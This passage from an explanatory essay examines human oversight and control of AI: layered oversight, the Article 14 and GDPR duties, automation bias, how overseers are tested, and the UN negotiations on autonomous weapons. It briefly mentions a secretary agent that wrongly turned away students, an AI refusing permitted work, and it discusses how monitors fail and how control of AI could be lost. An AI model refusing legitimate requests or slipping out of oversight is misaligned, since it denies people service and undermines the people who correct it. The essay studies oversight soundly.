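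The slower layers of control can reveal problems that the faster one can't. A program might miss bleeding slightly more often in women than in men, and this would show up only across many scans, just as it took a week of refusals to show that the secretary agent was turning away students. But by the time the designer can see such a pattern, many patients have gone home, whereas the radiologist, who sees only one case, can still act in time for that patient.

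The division isn't entirely tidy, because Gaube and colleagues define the compliance layer as monitoring in real time, but an officer who collects patients' reports and then orders retraining works much more slowly. The evidence for the framework is also limited. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a form for organisations to fill in and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. That is useful to know, but the exercise didn't measure whether using the form reduced harm.

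### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Several of the same researchers have also studied how reviewers experience delayed review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students had an AI assistant to discuss exercises with. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

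Delay made the tutors' job possible, because the students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far more than eight people could have followed live. Reading them later let the tutors pick some and skip the rest. The tutors generally found the workload bearable and liked being free to choose how to do the work.

The tutors were bothered that they couldn't tell whether their comments did any good. Seven of the eight raised this in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. For the first eight weeks, they monitored the assistant and wrote down corrections, but none of these reached it, because the lecturer wanted to see the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. The comments changed the assistant only once, in week nine, when the researchers condensed them into new instructions, mainly to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. A student who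 received bad advice in week two would have had that advice for seven weeks before the assistant changed.

The researchers also changed the tutors' software in week nine. The tutors liked a new filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with one another. They could also now write to a student directly, and some did so because it was a more immediate way to correct something. A message can clear up a misunderstanding before the exam, though it can't change the answer the student has already read.

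The tutors also had a problem unrelated to delay, which was that they disagreed with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what the assistant ought to do. One found that what looked like a fault in one conversation looked like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can display a standard or help people discuss it, but somebody has to choose the standard. The tutors were like someone managing the water tank with a late reading and a correction that didn't reach the tank, without having been told the right level.

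The study involved only eight tutors on one course, so it can't show how common these problems are, and the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. It also didn't measure whether the assistant improved or the students learned more. It does show that a review can easily lack a connection to the thing under review, even when the reviewers are conscientious.

### Is review afterwards a form of control?

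Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would say that the tutors were never in control. They use "control" only for operational measures that people take before or while a system acts, to prevent failures. For them, oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. Oversight can also be preventive, as when experts attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, but fixing those weaknesses then requires some form of control.

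Their case rests partly on older usage in the management literature, where they found control defined as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight meant watching what others do. They also have a practical reason, which is that rules such as the EU's AI Act require oversight without making clear what would count as oversight. In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a blog post about the paper, Manheim hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening or isn't possible. If reading old logs counted as control, a company could claim to control a system it had no way to stop.

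The best argument that delayed correction counts as control comes from control theory, where all feedback comes after the fact. A thermostat responds only once a room is already too cold and can't change what the temperature was before, but we still say it controls the temperature. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as this kind of feedback loop. By this reasoning, if the bank reviews the previous week's refusals every Monday and corrects the software, it controls its refusals in the same way, only more slowly.

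Manheim and Homewood can answer that only the correction is control, and that the reading just prompts it. They classify a change to a running system as a modification triggered by an oversight decision. This is consistent, but engineers use "control" for the whole loop, including the reading. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the split also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. The inspector is part of the system's control if the line and the inspector form one system, but oversees the line if they are separate. Baum and Laux's test avoids this difficulty because the inspector stops a faulty product before it reaches a customer, wherever one draws the boundary.

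The two sides can agree about most cases once each specifies what is being controlled. The bank's Monday review can control the rate of wrong refusals, but not the refusal a particular applicant received last Wednesday. Similarly, the thermostat controls the room's temperature over the day but not what it was ten minutes ago. How much this difference matters depends on whether the harm can be undone.

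| Harm | When it becomes too late to undo | What a review the next day can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent bank payment | When the bank can no longer recover the money | Often reverse the payment |
| A wrongly refused loan | When the seller finds another buyer | Reverse the refusal if the house is still available |
| A missed bleed in the brain | Possibly within hours | Call the patient back, perhaps too late |
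| A car hitting a child | On impact | Change the software for later trips |

Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an example of a mistake that people can correct afterwards at an acceptable cost, which they call remedial oversight. When harm is reversible, late review can achieve nearly as much as control during the decision, provided that someone detects the mistake. Detection isn't certain, because a faulty system can hide its own errors. For example, if software sends more police to a district because of the district's past crime figures, the extra officers will record more crime there, and the new figures will seem to confirm the prediction.

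Manheim and Homewood's distinction matters much more when harm is irreversible. Review after the event can still stop a mistake from being repeated, warn other companies and give managers a reason to be careful, but these benefits all go to people affected later and depend on there being a later occasion. A bank makes thousands of loan decisions and can improve with practice. If a system's worst outcome is a disaster that nobody recovers from, review comes too late to correct anything. Manheim and Homewood therefore regard passive oversight as insufficient to prevent loss of control of AI systems.

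Most irreversible harms fall between these two, because they happen to one person at a time. If the hospital's program misses one dangerous bleed every ten days and the hospital audits it every thirty days, about three patients will come to harm before the first correction. The audits let the hospital control the program's error rate, but it controls an individual patient's diagnosis only if a radiologist reads the scan in time for treatment.

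## When a power to intervene is too weak to count

A radiologist who reads a scan in time may still not control the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's program has already marked the scan as clear, forty more scans are waiting, and anyone who overrules the program has to fill in a form. The radiologist has the right to overrule the program, but that right amounts to control only if a person in this job could be expected to notice the program's mistakes and act on them.

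### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It counts an overseer as effective only if they meet all four conditions for doing so reliably: causal power (some available action would avert the danger), epistemic access (they know about both the danger and the action), self-control (they can carry the action through) and fitting intentions (they want to).

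Someone who oversees a factory robot could fail on any one of them.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | A failure on this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a relevant difference | The overseer sees the arm swing towards a worker and hits the stop button, but the button is dead |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do | The button works, but the screen shows only production totals |
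| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | After a double shift, the overseer reads the warning, means to press the button and nods off first |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | The overseer sees the danger and lets the robot run to earn a bonus |

Self-control is the hardest condition to isolate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone who has stopped paying attention also no longer knows what the vehicles are doing, so epistemic access fails too. Self-control is still worth listing separately because the remedy is different. Shorter shifts might help a person who has stopped looking at the screen, but putting more information on it won't.

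In this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The paper's example of bad intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions program and marks down applicants of colour whom the program ranked highly. This overseer has plenty of control, so fitting intentions are a condition of good oversight rather than of control.

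How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of an admissions program may need only the ability to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier, while the overseer of a factory robot needs a stop button. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. This makes their definition usable in many settings, but two inspectors could accept it and still disagree about whether the same radiologist meets it.

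Ordinary working conditions can weaken an overseer's control without removing any formal power. If overriding the program's answer requires a written report and approving it takes one click, people have a reason to approve. A personnel manager who must invite the strongest candidates and keep the selection fair may have to neglect one duty to fulfil the other. Nobody can use an option to override that lasts only a split second. People who see the program's answer first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. One suggested remedy is to withhold the answer until they have reached their own.

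Baum and Laux describe a slower way to lose independence. A doctor in intensive care oversees a system that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Over time, the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger comes to depend on the system's predictions. The doctor can still override a priority or raise an alarm the system has missed, but may no longer have the independent judgment needed to check the system, and so may overlook the same patients it does.

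### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

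The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The German credit agency SCHUFA had a similar defence, that the people who made the actual decisions worked for its customers. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a woman referred to as OQ, whom a lender turned down after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

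Article 22 applies only if there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The judges readily accepted that the processing was solely automated, since the question referred to them concerned a score that software had calculated. They found the effects serious enough based on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. They also read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

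The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally don't have that information.

As noted in a 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks often lent to people with poor scores, the same calculation might not count as a decision. A credit agency's legal position therefore depends partly on what its customers' employees do, which it doesn't control. The court relied on the fact that lenders nearly always followed a low score, and didn't examine how carefully anyone at the lender had read OQ's application.

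Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was a valid exception, which that court already seriously doubted.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its name. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

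The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

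Another article requires deployers to give these people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these provisions, but little about intentions. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. For example, even a bank employee who understands a credit score perfectly can't catch a mistyped income without seeing the application.

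Suppose this employee must click "approve" before any refusal goes out, and approves all 200 without reading one. The employee can stop any refusal by withholding approval, but is not an overseer as Baum and Laux define the term. An overseer is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

Whether the arrangement also breaches Article 14 depends on why the employee approves everything. If the employee has only two seconds for each case, can't see the applications, or has no authority to overrule the software, then nobody can effectively oversee the system in this setting, even though someone clicks to approve each decision. If the employee has plenty of time, good training and full authority but doesn't bother to check, the provider may have met its duty, because Article 14 concerns what people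 are able to do. The bank is then more likely to be at fault, because it chose the employee and should have noticed.

Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems to require only that a decision pass through a human. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the difference, because the court considered what usually determined the outcome rather than how the roles were formally divided.

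Article 14 does require human approval before action in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if the same blurred photographs mislead both reviewers, both will still confirm one in five.

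### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, instead of 2 August 2027.

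Official guidance on what makes oversight effective is still incomplete. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and opened them for comment (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). These guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026), are not binding, and they leave guidance on the requirements themselves to later documents. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A company therefore can't avoid Article 14 of the AI Act by adding a person to the process, as it might hope to do with Article 22 of the GDPR.

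A draft European standard deals specifically with human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published on 7 August with comments due by 7 October. It is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but a court can still find that nobody could effectively oversee the system.

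### Whether people catch the mistakes

Older research on automation had mixed results. When a system is usually right, people start to rely on its output instead of looking at the evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described how a long run without bad consequences can turn this into "learned carelessness". Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that giving people algorithmic risk assessments could make their decisions worse and less fair. In other studies, human operators did identify the system's errors. Most of these studies predate current AI systems, but they are a reason not to assume that a human check works.

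Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the grader was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some also picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep an overseer motivated but is a poor way to find errors. The workshops explored how people experience oversight, so they don't show how often people catch mistakes.

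A user who must approve every step an AI agent takes has a similar problem. If the secretary agent from the earlier example sends its owner 240 requests a day and she spends 15 seconds on each, they take an hour of her day. If only one request in a month would leak a confidential draft, she will have approved thousands of harmless ones before it arrives. Neither a high approval rate nor a small number of interruptions would show whether she was still reading the requests. She would probably have more control if the agent asked only about actions with serious consequences.

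The most informative recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), concerns responsibility more than detection. In it, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten trials, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine trials, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

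In this experiment, restricting people's choice of actions improved their performance only when it left them no real choice. People with one available action chose correctly more often than everyone else, but the AI had in effect chosen for them. People with two actions did not do significantly better than people with six, even though the AI had removed four unsafe ones.

Participants with a single action also felt less responsible for the crash. The paper compares the four groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and produces a statistic, *H*, that grows as the groups differ more. With *k* groups and *n* participants, a standard formula turns it into an effect size:

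$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}=\frac{98.87-4+1}{274-4}\approx 0.36$$

The number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers about responsibility. The same formula gives about 47% for correct choices, 21% for the feeling of having caused the outcome and 6% for the feeling of having known enough. By the usual rule of thumb, anything above 14% is a large effect. Felt responsibility differed between the group with one available action and the groups with several, but the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

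Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Someone who realised in the tenth trial that the AI's advice was wrong had no useful way to respond. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people notice AI errors, and the alarm had already done much of the detection for them. The participants were also recruited online, presumably had little experience with drones and faced no real consequences.

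Other research suggests that limiting people's options can help, even when they still have a choice. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program provides a short list that contains the right answer with a guaranteed probability. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from that list were more accurate than people who could choose freely, so the benefit of a restriction may depend on the task.

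### Testing an overseer

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways of checking whether a company complies with Article 14. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the company can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. A checklist is cheaper, but the employee who approves 200 refusals without reading them might pass it.

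The rate at which people override the system isn't a good substitute for such a test. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans, 30 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each reverse 30 refusals, an override rate of 3%. The careful reviewer finds all 30 mistakes, while the careless one picks refusals at random and on average corrects only about one mistake.

The bank could tell them apart by mixing in 50 invented applications that it knows the software has refused wrongly. If a reviewer reverses 40 of these, the catch rate is 80%, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The bank also has to check that the reviewer leaves correct refusals alone, since someone who reverses everything would catch every mistake.

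This kind of test works only if the bank knows which refusals are wrong. That is easy when someone has mistyped an income, but it is much harder to tell whether a decision is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as inaccurate results. A provider may measure fairness in hiring with a statistic, while EU courts have relied more on context to decide what counts as discrimination. In court proceedings, only another court proceeding can establish that a result was wrong. A bank can therefore measure how well its reviewers catch clerical errors, but a good score wouldn't prove that they protect applicants' rights.

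### Who gets the blame

If an overseer can't prevent harm, a rule that requires one may provide somebody to blame without making anyone safer. Faas and colleagues warn that restricting an overseer's choices can, in extreme cases, make them a scapegoat. Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that there is too little evidence that people can do what these policies expect, and that the presence of a human may make a flawed system look legitimate.

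The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, is an imperfect example because the driver had a brake pedal within reach and so had causal power. But Uber, not the driver, designed the job, which was to watch a car that usually drives itself well. Sterz and colleagues expect attention to fail in this kind of job.

By Sterz and colleagues' definition, a person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk, so a company that blames such a person makes a moral mistake. This argument may be little help to the person in court, since Sterz and colleagues warn that their account of responsibility is not a model for legal liability.

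The drone experiment suggests that responsibility can also disappear instead of shifting to someone else. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible themselves, but they did not hold the developer significantly more responsible. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its analysis found a difference between the groups with one and six available actions. The experiment measured only feelings, and people can be wrong about who is responsible. But if nobody involved thinks the developer is more responsible, the developer may feel little pressure to improve the design.

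The experiment also found that people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. A company could therefore mislead its human overseers into feeling in charge by adding one useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against this, and Sterz and colleagues argue that such pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the Act places its duties on companies. The provider breaks the law if the stop button doesn't work, and the deployer does so if the overseer has no training or authority. Both face substantial penalties. An organisation can also give other people the powers that the front-line overseer lacks. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, one program transcribes interviews and another evaluates the applicants. The transcripts contain more errors for some applicants, which may make their evaluations unfair. A recruiter who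 suspects this can ignore an evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Staff in the systemic layer can stop the evaluation program and warn everyone else, and compliance staff can also propose a permanent fix.

This solves much of the problem, provided that somebody in the organisation can actually notice and correct the fault. But even if the provider is fined, a prosecutor can still charge the overseer, and an employer can still fire them. The higher layers can also be as ineffective as the lowest one. Knight Capital's managers, for example, certified safeguards that were not connected to the orders. Compliance staff who only confirm that a recruiter has completed the training would repeat that mistake.

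Green, according to Sterz and colleagues, goes further. He wants institutions to take on more of the oversight, and to have evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. Under such a rule, a hospital would have to test whether its radiologists catch the program's errors before relying on the radiologists as a safeguard. If they couldn't, the hospital would have to find another safeguard or stop using the program for that purpose.

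Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require an overseer at all when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide. Removing the overseer has a drawback, because an applicant with an unusual case may need someone who can listen and has the power to make an exception. The drone overseers with only one available action had no comparable power. It would be more honest to say that the AI chose the action and to hold the company that deployed it responsible for the crash.

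## Autonomous weapons and control that varies with context

A ship's missile defence may have half a minute to shoot down an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to check each shot carefully, while a drone that patrols the sea for a week leaves people plenty of time. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on what human control should mean for both. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to write a standard whose requirements depend on the situation.

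A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, still requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions.

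### How the phrase lost its object

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted such control over every individual attack. Under its proposal, the people planning an attack would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. An operator would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the result.

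This was close to a complete control claim, because it covered who was in control, over what, with what information and by what means. But as Smith noted in 2016, others soon applied the phrase to weapons instead of attacks. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018). In this debate, the critical functions are selecting and attacking targets.

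Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar on a hill where there are no civilians, and the drone finds and attacks the radar by itself. The commander has met Article 36's conditions for the attack. If humans must control the weapon, a working recall signal might be enough, even if the commander knows nothing about the hill. If they must control the critical functions, perhaps nobody has the required control, because the drone performs those functions alone. A strict reading of this second requirement prohibits every autonomous weapon. Many campaigners and some governments wanted that prohibition, but others could support the same phrase while meaning something much weaker.

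### Judgment instead of control

The U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that omits the word "control".

A person can exercise judgment without having control. A commander may correctly conclude, from good information, that an attack will be lawful, and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. If a school bus drives up to the target a minute later, the commander can judge that the attack should stop but can't stop it. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

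The directive doesn't specify which level of judgment is appropriate. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden missile attacks. American policy therefore varies with context, though the Pentagon decides how. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that the United States opposes any fixed threshold of control because a fixed threshold would ignore the mission and what the system can do. In the American view, humanitarian law already requires human judgment where it matters.

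### What the expert group drafted

The expert group's draft combined the two vocabularies. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, asked governments what the adjective meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. He asked whether the law always requires human judgement and control while a weapon is selecting and engaging a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise them more indirectly beforehand. He also asked which factors should determine how much control is necessary and when, and circulated a background paper to help governments discuss this.

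By the time of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the prohibition had become a statement that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
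- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
- operating it under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations

The draft also kept a firm prohibition on using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

### Why area and time matter

The limits on area and duration matter because the world can change after a person has approved an attack. The larger the area and the longer the mission, the more civilians are likely to turn up whom nobody expected. If *r* is the number of civilian craft that enter each square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *T* the duration in hours and *m* the share of these craft that the weapon mistakes for targets, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

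$$E = r \times A \times T \times m$$

Suppose one civilian craft an hour enters every 1,000 square kilometres, and each weapon mistakes one in a thousand of them for a target.

| | Ship's missile defence | Week-long patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fast objects flying at the ship | Vessels that match a stored profile |
| Area | 300 km² | 10,000 km² |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 168 hours |
| Civilian craft entering | 0.1 | 1,680 |
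| Expected wrongful attacks | 0.0001 | 1.7 |
| Time for a person to step in | Seconds | Minutes or hours |

The patrol is almost 17,000 times as dangerous to civilians, although both weapons distinguish civilians from targets equally well. In practice, *m* would also depend on the type of target, since a missile is usually easier to tell from an airliner than a small warship is from a trawler.

The other measures help when the estimate is wrong. If the drone needs new authorisation after every attack, somebody can check the result of each attack before allowing the next. A recall signal lets the commander end the patrol if a fishing fleet arrives. Neither measure would help the ship much during an attack, because its crew has no time to examine one shot before the next. The crew controls the system mainly by deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

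### The last week in Geneva

The group's mandate ended with a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then, context had its own paragraph, and the chair was proposing to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the debates, records why delegates cared about the word order.

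Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom thought the new phrase better reflected how states control their armed forces, through rules and technical limits as well as people. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine controls itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because people have to work out what the law requires before they can apply it to the weapon.

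The delegates also disagreed about whether a decision made before launch is enough. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with humanitarian law. Ireland also wanted them to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which is impossible in air defence when threats arrive within seconds.

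Norway read the Irish wording as requiring less. Whenever the law requires a judgement, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. The law may require a new judgement during an attack, because attackers have a continuing duty to take care to spare civilians. On this reading, the ship's crew meets the requirement if it can switch off the automatic mode when an airliner approaches. A commander who can't recall the patrol drone doesn't meet it, because the duty to reconsider will probably arise during the week. This reading answers most of Singapore's objection, though "throughout the operation" expresses it unclearly.

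Pakistan saw a loophole in the word "provided". A state could decide in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully and claim to have met the requirement, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. The Pakistani delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who plans thoroughly and then launches a weapon that cannot be recalled has taken care but has no capacity to respond to the school bus.

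The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is quite close to Article 36's 2013 demand, which also concerned attacks.

### What survived

The group adopted its report by consensus, formally on 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair's summary of the result for the committee preparing the treaty's review conference. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", explains how people exercise them and sets out relevant measures. It therefore kept the new word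 order and the idea that some control is necessary. The chair's summary included neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate".

Some of the earlier text has been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
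|---|---|---|
| The standard | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Ethical considerations | States should have due regard for them | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Requirements in the draft of July 2026 | References removed |

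On 3 September the chair had also deleted a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some governments rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that governments already had.

The report defines the weapons it covers by what they can do, regardless of their purpose. The chair explained this a few hours before the adoption, according to a separate United Nations transcript. He also recorded an understanding that a weapon may be outside the definition if officers pick out a particular formation of vehicles, even if the weapon then selects among them. Under the same understanding, the definition covers a weapon that officers set to look for a class of vehicle if the weapon selects which ones to attack.

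At the same session, Turkey put on record its interpretation that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person authorised beforehand, for example to navigate or protect itself.

Turkey's point about constant control was not especially controversial, since even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted a firmer text, had accepted wording that ruled out a requirement for it. But both states wanted people to retain the capacity to act on their judgement, which Turkey's statement didn't mention. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

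Others thought the text too weak. Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was well below its expectations, partly because a few governments had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) had argued for keeping the specific measures on control and the requirements of predictability and traceability. The ICRC also wanted to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house becomes a lawful target if soldiers fight from it but stops being one after they leave, and a weapon programmed earlier may not detect the change.

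### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating rules to keep machines from killing without human control or accountability. By September, 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

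The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews reported that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

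Campaigners were less pleased, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

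For now, the most detailed international text on human control of weapons is a set of agreed elements that creates no new obligations, and governments can interpret it the way Turkey did.

### Whether a variable standard is empty

One objection to a standard like "context-appropriate" is that any government can declare its own level of control appropriate. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods. Nigeria and Bangladesh worried that the reference to indirect control could allow merely nominal human involvement.

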